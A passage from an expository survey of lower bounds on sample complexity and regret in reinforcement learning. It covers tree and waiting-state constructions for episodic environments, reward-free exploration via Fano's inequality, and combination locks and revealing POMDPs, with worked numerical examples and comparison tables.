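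The factor SA arises differently here than in the tree of copies. The two environments differ at only two state-actions, so the proof bounds the number of samples only for those two. SA appears because the sampling rule requires N samples of every state-action. If the agent could choose where to sample, the proof would need a separate alternative environment for each state-action, as in the bandit construction.

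## The tree with a waiting state: a construction for episodes of fixed length

When a task restarts after every H steps, a mistake can lose the agent at most the reward from the rest of that episode, so H takes the place of the diameter. But the agent also has more to learn, because the right action can depend on the step within the episode. Domingues and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound, in an environment where the agent must find the right step as well as the right state and action.

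### Stages

A stage is the position of a step within its episode, from 1 to H. The best action can depend on the stage. Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of software that prepares students for an exam. It may be best to space out the practice when many days are left, but intensive practice may be better on the last day, even if the student's knowledge is the same.

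In that example the best action depends on the stage, but the student may learn in the same way throughout. In a stage-dependent environment, the transition probabilities can also change from stage to stage. The agent then has to learn about HSA combinations of stage, state and action, and it may learn nothing about the next stage from what it observes at the current one. The bounds below are stated in terms of the number of episodes, T, which corresponds to HT steps.

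### What was missing before 2021

Dann and Brunskill proved a lower bound of order SAH²/ε² episodes for transitions that stay the same at every stage. Their environment has S − 3 bandits, and the agent meets one of them at random in each episode. The arm it pulls leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step until the episode ends, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. A policy's value is an average over all the bandits, so a policy can be within ε of the best and still choose badly in some of them. The proof therefore has to show that an agent can do no better than spread its effort evenly across the bandits.

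Their theorem covers only algorithms that return a deterministic policy, and it requires ε to be below about H/35,000. The bound also hardly depends on δ. For δ below 0.00023, the confidence factor is log(4/(δ + 0.00023)), which stays between 9.1 and 9.8 even as δ approaches zero.

*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) states a lower bound on regret of order √(H³SAT) for stage-dependent transitions. Jin and colleagues start from the two-state environment of Jaksch and colleagues, with a travel time slightly shorter than an episode, and give each stage its own good action. Each stage occurs once per episode, so T episodes yield at most T observations relevant to any one stage, instead of up to HT. This raises the bound by a factor of √H over the √(H²SAT) bound for fixed transitions. They sketch the argument for two states and two actions, and call the formal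 proof an easy exercise. According to Domingues and colleagues, nobody had published a precise proof even of the weaker bound for fixed transitions.

Domingues and colleagues credit Jiang and colleagues (2017), Dann and colleagues (2017) and Yin and colleagues (2020) with earlier sample-complexity bounds that contain the extra factor H and are proved using parallel bandits. Their own theorem also covers algorithms that return randomised policies and choose when to stop.

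### Building the environment

The worked example has A = 2 actions, S = 10 states and episodes of H = 12 steps. The environment has four parts.

- **The waiting state.** Every episode starts here. One action keeps the agent waiting, and any other sends it to the root of the tree. It must leave by stage W, which is 4 in the example. (The formula in the paper allows one more stage of waiting, but the proof needs this version.)
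- **The tree.** Each action leads with certainty to a different branch. The tree has d levels, and its last level consists of L leaves. In the example d = 3, so there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 states in the tree, and L = 4.
- **The good and the bad state.** In the reference environment, every action at a leaf leads to either state with probability ½. The agent then stays there until the episode ends.
- **The reward.** Only the good state gives a reward, which is 1 per step from stage W + d + 1 onwards. This leaves R = H − W − d rewarded steps, or 5 in the example.

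The delay in the reward makes all times of leaving the waiting state equally attractive. An agent that leaves at stage 1 acts at a leaf at stage 4, and one that leaves at stage 4 acts at a leaf at stage 7. Both are in the good or the bad state by stage 8, when the rewards begin. Without the delay, the agent would earn more by leaving early and would have a reason to ignore the later stages.

In each alternative environment, one combination of stage, leaf and action leads to the good state with probability ½ + b. At any other stage, the same action at the same leaf leads there with probability ½.

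### One pull per episode

The agent makes exactly one visit to a leaf in each episode and takes one action there. Because it controls everything before that action and everything after it is fixed, an episode is a single pull of a bandit with M = WLA arms. In the example, the agent has 4 leaving times, 4 leaves and 2 actions, so M = 32.

If W is H/3, then M is of order HSA. Each level of the tree has A times as many states as the one above, so at least a quarter of all states are leaves. M is therefore at least HSA/12, which is 20 in the example.

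The tree replaces the chance event in the parallel bandits of Dann and Brunskill. An agent that can walk to any leaf faces one large bandit with a single good arm, so the proof no longer needs to average over many small ones. The walk is short because the number of levels grows only as the base-A logarithm of S.

### From the returned policy to the number of episodes

Suppose an algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is less than ε below the best. Domingues and colleagues prove a lower bound on the expected number of episodes it needs in the reference environment. All policies are equally good there, but the algorithm cannot establish this until it has ruled out the alternative environments.

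1. **The value gap.** Let q be the probability that the returned policy makes the special combination. The value of the policy is R(½ + bq), and the best possible value is R(½ + b). Setting b = 2ε/R makes the loss 2ε(1 − q), so the policy is good enough exactly when q is above ½. In the example b = 0.2, and the best policy earns 3.5 on average, compared with 2.5 for a policy that never makes the special combination.
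2. **The good event.** For each combination c, let G_c be the event that the returned policy makes c with probability above ½. All the environments agree until the agent acts at a leaf, so this probability depends only on the policy. The guarantee of the algorithm means that G_c has probability at least 1 − δ in the alternative for c.
3. **The KL step.** The reference and the alternative for c differ only at c. By the KL equality and the comparison of yes-or-no answers, the expected number of visits N_c in the reference satisfies

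E₀[N_c] × ½ log(1/(1 − 4b²)) ≥ (1 − P₀(G_c)) log(1/δ) − log 2.

4. **The sum.** Each episode adds one visit to one combination, so the visits N_c add up to the number of episodes. The probabilities P₀(G_c) add up to at most 1. A randomised policy may divide its choices among several combinations, but their probabilities sum to 1, so at most one of them exceeds ½. At most one event G_c can therefore occur for any history.

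Summing the KL step over all combinations, and replacing the divergence by its upper bound of 4b² = 16ε²/R², gives

E₀[episodes] ≥ (R²/(16ε²)) × ((M − 1) log(1/δ) − M log 2).

For δ up to 1/16, the second factor is at least (M/2) log(1/δ). Inserting M ≥ HSA/12 and R ≥ H/3 gives the theorem:

E₀[episodes] ≥ (H³SA/(3456ε²)) × log(1/δ).

The theorem requires ε ≤ H/24, which keeps b at or below ¼, and H ≥ 3d, which leaves enough time for the walk.

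The factor H³ arises differently here than in the construction with the self-repeating state, where the informative coin had a variance of order 1/H. This coin is nearly fair, so its variance is about ¼. Two of the three factors of H come from the R rewarded steps that depend on one flip, and the third from the number of stages at which the special combination might lie.

### The bound in numbers

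With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the theorem gives a lower bound of about 184 episodes. The same environment supports a much higher bound, but each simplification in the proof lowers it. The table starts with the tightest bound and adds the simplifications one at a time.

| Calculation | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Exact divergence, with the least favourable probabilities P₀(G_c) | 1,587 |
| Exact divergence, with the inequality in the KL step | 1,383 |
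| Divergence of 0.087 replaced by 4b² = 0.16 | 754 |
| Second factor replaced by (M/2) log(1/δ) | 460 |
| L = 4 replaced by S/4 = 2.5, and R = 5 by H/3 = 4 | 184 |

The last step accounts for the difference between 460 and 184. It reduces the number of leaves by a factor of 1.6 and the square of the number of rewarded steps by about 1.56, a combined factor of 2.5. This step lets us state the theorem in terms of H, S and A alone, so it is unnecessary for a particular environment.

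For comparison, an agent that knows the structure could try each of the 32 combinations 402 times and return the one with the most successes. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that these 12,864 episodes are enough.

The prover also has to choose W. A longer wait creates more combinations but leaves fewer rewarded steps, so the special combination needs a larger advantage to keep the value gap at 2ε, and a larger advantage is easier to detect. The next table uses the exact divergence.

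| Last stage for leaving, W | Combinations | Rewarded steps | Advantage b | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.125 | 827 |
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 0.167 | 1,516 |
| 4 | 32 | 5 | 0.2 | 1,383 |
| 6 | 48 | 3 | 0.333 | 623 |

To leading order, the bound is proportional to W(H − d − W)², which is largest at W = (H − d)/3. This value of W is 3 in the example, so the standard choice of W = H/3 weakens the bound only slightly.

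The theorem also gives a lower bound on the number of mistakes, meaning episodes in which the agent's policy is more than ε below the best. Suppose an agent plays a deterministic policy in each episode and makes at most n mistakes. After 2n + 1 episodes, it has played the special combination in most of them, so its behaviour reveals the best policy. The lower bound on mistakes is therefore about half the theorem's lower bound on episodes. In the example, for every such agent there is an environment in which it has more than a 1% chance of making over 91 mistakes.

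### The regret bound

For regret, Domingues and colleagues use the same environments and the bandit argument of Auer and colleagues. An agent loses Rb in every episode in which it misses the special combination. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of episodes in which it makes combination c is at most √2 × b√(E₀[N_c]) higher in the alternative for c than in the reference. Averaging over all M alternatives gives

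average regret ≥ TRb × (1 − 1/M − √2 × b√(T/M)).

The best value of b is close to √(M/(8T)), which gives the bound R(1 − 1/M)²√(MT)/(4√2). Domingues and colleagues leave out the square on 1 − 1/M, but their final constant still holds, so the regret is at least √(H³SAT)/(48√6) for T ≥ HSA. This confirms the rate that Jin and colleagues had sketched.

In the example with 100,000 episodes, the best b is 0.0061. An agent that never makes the special combination loses about 3,060 in total. The intermediate formula gives a lower bound of 1,484 on the regret, and the theorem gives 500.

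Chen and colleagues reach the same rate without a tree. Their environments have two states. One gives a reward of 1 per step, but at each step the agent has a probability of about 1/H of moving to the other, where it gets no reward for the rest of the episode. At each stage, one action lowers this probability by order ε/H². The good action can differ from stage to stage, so A actions give A^H environments. An agent can make up to H informative observations per episode instead of one, but each adds only about ε²/H³ to the divergence, and observations at one stage do not help at another. For S states, they use S/2 separate copies and start each episode in a random one.

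Chen and colleagues prove a bound of order min(√(H³SAT), HT) for any number of episodes, whereas the theorem of Domingues and colleagues needs at least HSA episodes, which is 240 in the example. An agent can lose at most HT, so in some environment it loses a constant fraction of that maximum during roughly the first HSA episodes.

### The same transitions at every stage

If the transitions must be the same at every stage, an action that is good at a leaf is always good there. Waiting then adds no new combinations, so Domingues and colleagues remove the waiting state and start each episode at the root. The number of arms drops from order HSA to order SA. The bounds become SAH²/ε² × log(1/δ) episodes and √(H²SAT) regret, and this time the confidence factor grows without limit as δ shrinks.

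With H = 12, removing the waiting state changes little, because the agent can no longer choose when to leave but gains rewarded steps. The exact number of episodes falls from 1,383 to 1,054. With H = 120 and the same tree, it falls from 3.7 million to about 183,000, a factor of 20.

These results agree with the earlier bounds for generative models when both are counted in steps. Each episode has H steps, so H² episodes are H³ steps, the rate that Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues found for fixed transitions. Similarly, H³ episodes are H⁴ steps, which matches Barua and Khodadadian's bound for transitions that change.

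### When the tree is too deep

If the number of states doesn't fit a full tree, Domingues and colleagues build a balanced tree from some of the states, extend its shorter branches so that all leaves are at the same depth, and merge the unused states into the good or bad state. These adjustments change only the constant in the lower bound.

A tree with more than H/3 levels is a bigger problem, because the walk uses up the time for waiting and collecting rewards. The solution is again to use fewer states, about A^(H/3 − 2) of them. The sample complexity bound then becomes, up to a constant,

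min(S, A^(H/3 − 2)) × (H³A/ε²) × log(1/δ).

When S is very large, the second term in the minimum applies and the bound grows exponentially with H, because each additional level multiplies the number of leaves by A. With 4 actions and H = 30, the limit is 4⁸, or 65,536 states, and three more steps per episode multiply it by 4. The bound never exceeds its usual form with the full S, so long episodes alone do not make an environment with few states exponentially hard.

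### Which algorithms match the bounds

The table lists guarantees for stage-dependent transitions, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Guarantee | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI (2017) | √(H³SAT) regret | For large T |
| Q-learning with exploration bonuses (2018) | √(H⁴SAT) regret | No, too large by √H |
| BPI-UCBVI (2020) | SAH³/ε² episodes | For small ε |
| MVP, in its 2023 analysis | √(H³SAT) regret and SAH³/ε² episodes | For all T and ε |

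UCBVI was designed for fixed transitions, but an agent can use it here by treating each pair of a state and a stage as a separate state. The number of states grows from S to HS, so the regret grows from √(H²SAT) to √(H³SAT).

Domingues and colleagues list the Q-learning algorithm of Jin and colleagues as matching the lower bound, apparently because the two papers define T differently. Jin and colleagues use T for the number of steps, and their guarantee of √(H³SAT) becomes √(H⁴SAT) when T is the number of episodes. Jin and colleagues describe their guarantee as a factor of √H above the optimum.

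MVP estimates the transition probabilities and plans with optimistic values for state-action pairs it has seen too rarely. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020) introduced it for transitions that stay the same at every stage, with rewards scaled so that an episode yields at most 1. Its regret is then of order √(SAT) + S²A and depends on the horizon H only through logarithms. The paper notes that stage-dependent transitions unavoidably add a factor of √H to the first term. Multiplying that term by H to return to rewards of up to 1 per step gives √(H³SAT), which matches the tree's lower bound.

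Earlier algorithms reached the optimal rate only after a long initial period. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a new analysis showing that a version of MVP matches the lower bound from the first episode on.

The upper and lower bounds match only in rate, and the logarithmic factors can be large. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees regret of at most the smaller of HT and √(SAH³T log⁵(SAHT/δ)), up to a constant. In the example with 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.01, the logarithms multiply the second term by about 2,170. If the constant is 1, the smaller term is then HT, or 1.2 million, and that bound holds for any agent.

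Some algorithms, such as Q-learning, save memory by not storing a model of the environment. Chen and colleagues report that the best of them reaches the optimal rate only after an initial period of order SA times a power of H. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm can be optimal from the start and still save memory.

An agent with a less demanding goal can sometimes avoid the factor SA. *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Li and Cheung, 2026) studies an agent that must only find a policy whose value reaches a given threshold, or correctly report that none exists. If such a policy exists, the log(1/δ) term in their algorithm's sample complexity is of order H²/(best value − threshold)² × log(1/δ), independent of S and A. As in the bandit with a promised good arm, the agent can search at low confidence and then test a single candidate at high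 confidence.

In the tree, this saving disappears when no policy reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3. In each alternative, the best policy earns 3.5, so the agent needs to confirm only one combination. In the reference environment, every policy earns 2.5, and the agent must rule out all 32 combinations before it can report that no policy is good enough. By the same KL comparison, this takes at least about 1,650 episodes.

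## Exploring before the reward is known: many alternatives at once

In the constructions so far, the agent had to find a good policy for one reward function and could use that reward to decide where to explore. Suppose instead that it learns the reward only after exploring. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) proved in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that such an agent needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes, S times as many as for a single known reward. Comparing two environments cannot produce this extra factor of S, so their proof compares exponentially many.

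### Two phases

In reward-free exploration, the agent first runs episodes in which it sees states but no rewards. It then receives a reward function and must compute a policy within ε of the best, using only the data it has already collected. With probability at least 1 − δ, this must work for every possible reward function. Jin and colleagues motivate the setting with engineers who adjust a reward by trial and error until the agent behaves as they want, and who would otherwise have to collect new data for each version.

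*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) studies an easier task, reward-agnostic exploration. The agent still explores without rewards, but afterwards it faces only a fixed list of reward functions that does not depend on its data. If the length of the list is at most polynomial in S, A and H, the extra factor of S disappears.

### One number or a whole distribution

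Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 next states, all equally likely, and half of them give a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An agent that knows the rewards needs to estimate only the average reward. After 10,000 tries, the standard error of its estimate is 0.005, however many next states there are.

An agent that doesn't know the rewards has to estimate 1,000 probabilities, and each estimate is typically off by about a third. For a fixed reward, most of these errors cancel. But an adversary who knows the true probabilities and sees the data can place a reward of 1 on exactly the states that the agent saw more often than expected. The errors then add up, and the agent overestimates the average reward by about 0.126. Reducing this error to 0.005 would take about 640 times as many tries, and this factor grows in proportion to the number of next states.

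Chen and colleagues make the same point by showing that an agent can estimate the value of a fixed policy with up to S times fewer samples than it would need to learn the transition probabilities under that policy, which form a table with S² entries.

The example concerns one method of estimation, but a lower bound must hold for every method. Two environments are not enough to prove a bound that grows with the number of next states, because telling one slightly uneven distribution from the uniform one takes the same number of samples for 1,000 next states as for ten. Adding an alternative for each action, as in the one-better-arm family, increases the bound only by a factor of A. The required number of samples grows with the number of next states only if the agent must identify one distribution among very many.

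### A packing of distributions

Jin and colleagues start with a single decision state, where each of A actions leads to one of 2n final states. Let v be a list of 2n signs, half of them +1 and half −1. The corresponding distribution gives final state s the probability

(1 + αv(s)) / (2n),

so its total variation distance from the uniform distribution is α/2. They choose the lists so that any two agree on between 45% and 55% of the final states. Any two of the distributions are then at least 0.45α apart, almost as far from each other as from the uniform distribution. A set whose members all keep a minimum distance from one another is a packing.

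Random lists almost always have this property. Two of them agree too much or too little with probability at most 4n × exp(−n/100). If each of the A actions has M candidate lists of its own, there are fewer than (AM)² pairs, so a suitable set exists as long as (AM)² × 4n × exp(−n/100) is at most 1. For large n, log M can therefore be about n/200, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of states.

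### Fano's inequality

Let P₁, …, P_M be the distributions of the history in M environments, and P₀ its distribution in any reference environment. Fano's inequality states that every test that tries to name the environment has

average error ≥ 1 − (average of KL(P_j‖P₀) + log 2) / log M.

The lower bound on the average divergence follows from the comparison of yes-or-no answers. Suppose we pick j uniformly at random from the M environments and ask whether the test names j. If the history comes from environment j, the answer is yes with probability 1 − e, where e is the average error. If it comes from the reference, the history is unrelated to j, so the answer is yes with probability 1/M. The average divergence is therefore at least kl(1 − e, 1/M), which is at least (1 − e) log M − log 2.

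For one action, let the reference be the environment in which that action leads to a uniformly random final state. Each try of the action adds about α²/2 to the divergence. If the agent must identify the candidate with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least about

((1 − δ) log M − log 2) / (α²/2)

tries on average. Since log M is of order n, the total over all actions is of order nA/α². The table uses 10 actions, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1.

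| Final states | Candidates per action | Tries per action, by Fano | Tries per action, from two environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 610,000 | 2,256 | 351 |
| 16,384 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5,874 | 351 |
| 32,768 | 1.5 × 10³² | 13,172 | 351 |

With fewer than about 2,600 final states, the random lists are not guaranteed to contain a packing, so these constants are far from the best possible.

The expected number of tries is now averaged over the alternatives instead of taken under the reference. Chen and colleagues also give a bound with the order reversed, KL(P₀‖P_j), based on Pinsker's inequality, and note that it generally loses a factor of log M. This loss is harmless in their constructions, but here the factor of n comes entirely from log M.

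### The reward that exposes too little exploration

Fano's inequality applies to an agent that names the candidates, but a reward-free agent only returns policies. Jin and colleagues therefore design rewards under which the policies reveal the candidates. Take an action a with a candidate list v, and another action a′ with a candidate list v′. The reward in final state s is

ν(s) = ½ + ⅓v(s) + ⅙v′(s),

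which is always 1, ⅔, ⅓ or 0.

For example, suppose there are four final states, α = 0.2, v = (+, +, −, −) and v′ = (+, −, +, −), so the rewards are 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. Suppose also that action 2 follows v′, which gives it an average reward of 0.533. If action 1 follows v, its average is 0.567 and it is the better choice. If action 1 instead follows (+, −, −, +), its average is 0.5 and action 2 is better. An agent that has tried action 1 too rarely cannot tell these cases apart, so it will choose the worse action in one of them.

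If v is the right candidate for action a, then a is the best action by more than α/12, whatever a′ and v′ are. If v is wrong, then a′ is the best action by more than α/12 for some choice of a′ and v′. In either case, a policy within α/24 of the best must take the best action more than half the time. The right candidate is therefore the one for which the agent's policies take a more than half the time under every reward of this form. Checking this takes almost A²M² different rewards, far more than anyone would use, but the reward-free guarantee covers them all.

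### From one state to a tree

To get the second factor of S, Jin and colleagues place n decision states at the leaves of a binary tree. All of them lead to the same 2n final states, where the agent stays until the episode ends. The environment has at most 4n states. As in the tree of Domingues and colleagues, the agent can reach any decision state but tries only one action there per episode.

The reward now has two parts. One decision state x gives a reward of 1, and each final state s gives ν(s) per step. The distributions are so close to uniform that no choice elsewhere can make up for missing the reward at x. A good policy must therefore go to x with probability at least ½. Once there, how much it earns from the second part of the reward depends on what the agent has learned about x.

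1. The agent collects ν(s) for at least half of the episode, so a choice at x that is worse by g per step costs at least gH/4.
2. A policy within ε of the best must therefore choose at x within 4ε/H of the best. Setting this equal to α/24 gives α = 96ε/H.
3. By the bound for a single decision state, the agent needs on the order of nA/α², or nAH²/ε², visits to x.
4. The same holds for each of the n decision states, and an episode visits only one of them. The total is of order n²AH²/ε², which is S²AH²/ε².

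Their theorem allows ε up to ¼, but the proof covers a smaller range. A larger ε requires a larger α, and the reward at x must still outweigh any difference in the later rewards. Chen and Zhang (2026) rebuild the argument in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* and require ε ≤ 1/192.

In ordinary lower bounds, S counts the states from which the agent must learn a transition, and one number is unknown at each state-action pair. The second S here counts the states to which the transitions lead. This extra factor comes from rewards like ν, which spread small differences over all the final states. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simpler explanation, that a reward can punish an agent by putting all its weight on a state the agent has neglected. That doesn't account for the extra factor, because the worst cases for a single known reward already force the agent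 to check every state.

The extra S adds to the reliability term, log(1/δ), instead of multiplying it. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports earlier guarantees proportional to S + log(1/δ). With 100 states, reducing the failure probability δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises this sum by only 9%, while log(1/δ) triples.

### Adding the stage

Jin and colleagues' bound holds even if transitions are the same at every stage. When transitions can change between stages, the best algorithms needed on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes, and Li and colleagues conjectured that the extra factor of H was unavoidable. Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved this conjecture in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*.

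The construction reuses the single-state block unchanged and lets the agent wait at the root of the tree for up to H/4 steps. Each decision state has a separate set of hidden distributions for each possible arrival time, so the agent has nH/4 blocks to learn instead of n, but each episode still yields one observation from one block.

In the tree of Domingues and colleagues, all leaving times were equally attractive. Ridel and Cohen can choose the reward after exploration, so they use it to favor one leaving time. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it waits until the intended stage, and another 1 for reaching the intended decision state on time. A policy that leaves too early or too late, or takes a wrong turn, loses at least 1 of these early rewards.

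Their theorem allows two actions, but the root needs three, one for waiting and two for the branches. Chen and Zhang fix this by adding a separate waiting state in front of the tree.

Ridel and Cohen also give an algorithm for reward-agnostic exploration. Up to logarithms, it needs on the order of SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε episodes, while the algorithm of Li and colleagues needs SAH³/ε² + S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε. The first term is the same in both bounds and is optimal, and it dominates once ε is small enough. With 10 states, 2 actions and 12 steps, and ignoring constants, ε must be below about 0.008 for the new algorithm and below about 0.00000007 for the old one.

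### Is it the secrecy or the number of rewards?

An agent that must serve every reward faces two difficulties: it does not know the rewards while exploring, and there are very many of them. Chen and Zhang separate the two by showing the agent all M reward functions before it starts. They still obtain a lower bound of order

SAH³ × min(S, log M) / ε².

When the number of rewards M is of order e^S, this bound matches the full reward-free bound, so the extra factor S comes from the number of rewards, not from hiding them during exploration. The proof requires separate rewards to expose each candidate, so a shorter list of rewards supports only a smaller packing. With 100 states, a million rewards give log M = 13.8, and log M reaches 100 only at about 10⁴³ rewards.

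Multiplying out the constants in the proof gives a lower bound of roughly S²AH³/ε² divided by five billion, so the theorem establishes the rate but not a realistic number of episodes.

The table lists the results for transitions that change with the stage, without constants and logarithmic factors other than log M.

| Rewards the agent must serve | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One, known in advance | SAH³/ε² (Domingues and colleagues) | SAH³/ε² |
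| M, known in advance | SAH³ min(S, log M)/ε² (Chen and Zhang) | SAH³ log M/ε² |
| Polynomially many, revealed afterwards | SAH³/ε², as for one reward | SAH³/ε² for small ε (Ridel and Cohen) |
| All, revealed afterwards | S²AH³/ε² (Ridel and Cohen) | S²AH³/ε² (Li and colleagues) |

These rates also determine when reward-free exploration is worthwhile. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* compares it with exploring separately for each of k rewards and finds that it needs fewer samples once k exceeds roughly S. If all k rewards are known in advance, the better comparison is with learning them jointly, which increases the number of samples by only a factor of log k. Reward-free exploration then has an advantage only when k is exponentially large in S, or when nobody can list the rewards beforehand.

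When an environment has too many states to list, it is less clear how many extra episodes an agent needs to prepare for every reward. *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning under Low-Rank MDPs* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) studies environments whose transition probabilities depend on d unknown features of each state-action pair. With H steps per episode and A actions, it proves a lower bound of order HdA/ε² episodes and gives a reward-free algorithm that needs on the order of H³d²A(d² + A)/ε². For 20 steps, 10 features and 5 actions, the two differ by a factor of 420,000. The lower bound applies to any algorithm that finds a good policy, so it does not isolate the extra episodes needed to prepare for every reward.

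## Informative places that are almost never reached: exponential lower bounds

Most of the lower bounds so far grow as powers of the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. The bound from the tree of Domingues and colleagues grows exponentially only when the number of states does too. A combination lock gives exponential growth with just two states per step, because the agent can't tell which of the two it is in.

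### A lock with one right sequence

The agent chooses one of A actions at each of H steps, starting in a good state. In each good state, one right action leads to the next good state, and any other action leads to a bad state. In a bad state, every action leads to the next bad state. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if it has taken all H right actions, and 0 otherwise. Good and bad states look the same, so the agent cannot tell before the end whether it has taken a wrong action.

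As in the 20-digit lock example for the reach-probability bound, no sequence earns a reward in the reference environment, and a different one does in each of the A^H alternatives. The agent can try at most N sequences in N episodes, so at least one alternative is within a total variation distance of N/A^H of the reference. With A = 2 and H = 30, there are 1,073,741,824 sequences, so this distance is at most about 0.00093 after a million episodes.

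Suppose the agent must name the right sequence with probability at least 1 − δ. Its chance of naming a sequence in that sequence's alternative is at most its chance of naming it in the reference plus its chance of having entered it. Averaged over all alternatives, this is at most (N + 1)/A^H, so

N ≥ (1 − δ)A^H − 1.

For δ = 0.05, the agent needs about 1.02 billion episodes. This bound is exact because an agent can achieve it by trying the sequences in random order without repetition and guessing if it has not found the right one. That agent succeeds with probability (N + 1)/A^H.

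### The same lock with visible states

If the agent can see whether it is in a good or a bad state, it learns after each step whether its action was right. In every episode it can repeat the right actions it already knows and try an untried action at the first unknown step. Each failed episode rules out one wrong action, so the agent opens the lock within H(A − 1) + 1 episodes, or 31 in the example.

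An agent that can distinguish the states but doesn't know which are good needs only a little longer. The lock has at most 2HA = 120 state-action pairs, and the agent can plan each episode to include at least one it has not tried. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari note that standard algorithms, which are optimistic about untried actions, solve this version in a number of episodes polynomial in H.

Seeing the states does not help an agent that acts at random. It enters the right sequence once in 1.07 billion episodes on average. An ε-greedy agent takes the action that looks best, except in a fraction ε of steps, when it acts at random. It does no better at first, because all actions in the lock look equally good until the first reward. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) describes such strategies as exponentially less efficient than exploration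 that plans ahead.

Doubling the length of the lock to 60 steps raises the planning agent's limit from 31 episodes to 61. If the states are hidden, it raises the number of sequences from about 10⁹ to about 10¹⁸. A long path therefore makes exploration hard only if the agent cannot see its progress.

### When observations hide the state

With hidden states, the lock is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The next state still depends only on the current state and action, but the agent receives an observation instead of seeing the state. (In other environments the hidden part is the reward rule.)

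Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford use a noisy lock whose observations show only the step number. The final reward is 1 with probability ½ + ε after the right action sequence and with probability ½ after any other. Each episode is then equivalent to one pull of a bandit with A^H arms, so the argument of Auer and colleagues gives a lower bound of order A^H/ε² episodes. For A = 2, H = 30 and ε = 0.1, the argument implies that an agent with 1.49 billion episodes has an average chance of at most about 1/6 of finding the right sequence.

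Two common assumptions do not remove this bound on their own. The first restricts the agent to policies that use only the current observation. The lock has 2³⁰ such policies, one for each sequence. In ordinary supervised learning, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. That logarithm is only about 21 here, but in supervised learning each example tests every candidate, while an episode in the lock tests only one.

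Under the other assumption, the agent has a list of candidate value functions that includes the correct one. Each candidate in the lock assigns a value of ½ + ε to the beginnings of one sequence and ½ to everything else, so the agent again has to test each candidate separately.

Combining the assumptions does help. The value of an action must then depend only on the current observation, and the agent must have a list of N candidates for this value function that includes the correct one. The lock fails the first condition because the same observation appears in the good and the bad state, but the right action is worth more in the good one. For environments that meet both conditions and have deterministic transitions, Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford give an algorithm that needs on the order of MA²H⁶ log(N)/ε³ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where M is the largest number of hidden states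 at any step.

### Observations that reveal something

A POMDP can also be easier to learn because its observations carry some information about the hidden state. It is single-step revealing if one can recover the probabilities of the hidden states from the probabilities of the observations. This recovery multiplies an error in the observation probabilities by at most 1/α, where the constant α measures how revealing the observations are. With two hidden states, α is at most the total variation distance between their observation distributions. In the lock this distance is 0, so the condition fails.

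The m-step version of the condition uses the next m observations and the m − 1 actions between them. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) proves that the number of episodes needed can still grow exponentially with m. Its environment is a lock that shows the same observation until step m and then reveals whether the agent is in the good or the bad state. The right m − 1 actions lead to different final observations from the two states, so the condition holds. But finding these actions takes the agent on the order of A^(m−1) episodes. With two actions, A^(m−1) is 4 for m = 3 and about 537 million for m = 30.

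Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, show how the cost depends on the quality of the observations. In simplified form, their environment for m = 2 has three parts:

- **A tree.** As in the construction of Domingues and colleagues, one combination of step, leaf and action is special. It leads to the good state of a lock with probability ε, and every other combination leads to the bad state.
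- **A lock.** The agent earns a high reward if it starts in the good state and enters the right sequence.
- **A test.** The agent can give up its chance of a reward by taking a known revealing action, which produces one of O possible observations. From the bad state, all of them are equally likely. From the good state, their distribution is at a total variation distance of σ from uniform.

The observations form pairs. In the good state, one member of each pair is slightly more likely than the other, and the prover chooses which one at random. A single observation therefore carries no information, and the agent must see the same observation twice or both members of a pair to learn anything. This raises the number of samples needed to detect a difference of σ from order 1/σ² to order √O/σ², where O is the number of possible observations.

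Even the special combination reaches the good state only with probability ε, so the agent must detect a difference of εσ. Ignoring constants, this takes 100 million samples for each combination in the tree when O = 10,000, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. An agent that knew the favoured members would need only a million per combination.

For single-step revealing POMDPs, a similar construction gives a lower bound of order

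min(S√O × AH/(α²ε²), SA^(H/2) × H/ε²).

The second term covers an agent that ignores the test and guesses the sequence. The best upper bound Chen, Wang and colleagues list also contains 1/(α²ε²), so the dependence on α and ε is settled. When O is at least SA, that upper bound is still larger than the first term by a factor of H²S√O. With 10 states and 10,000 observations, S√O alone is 1,000.

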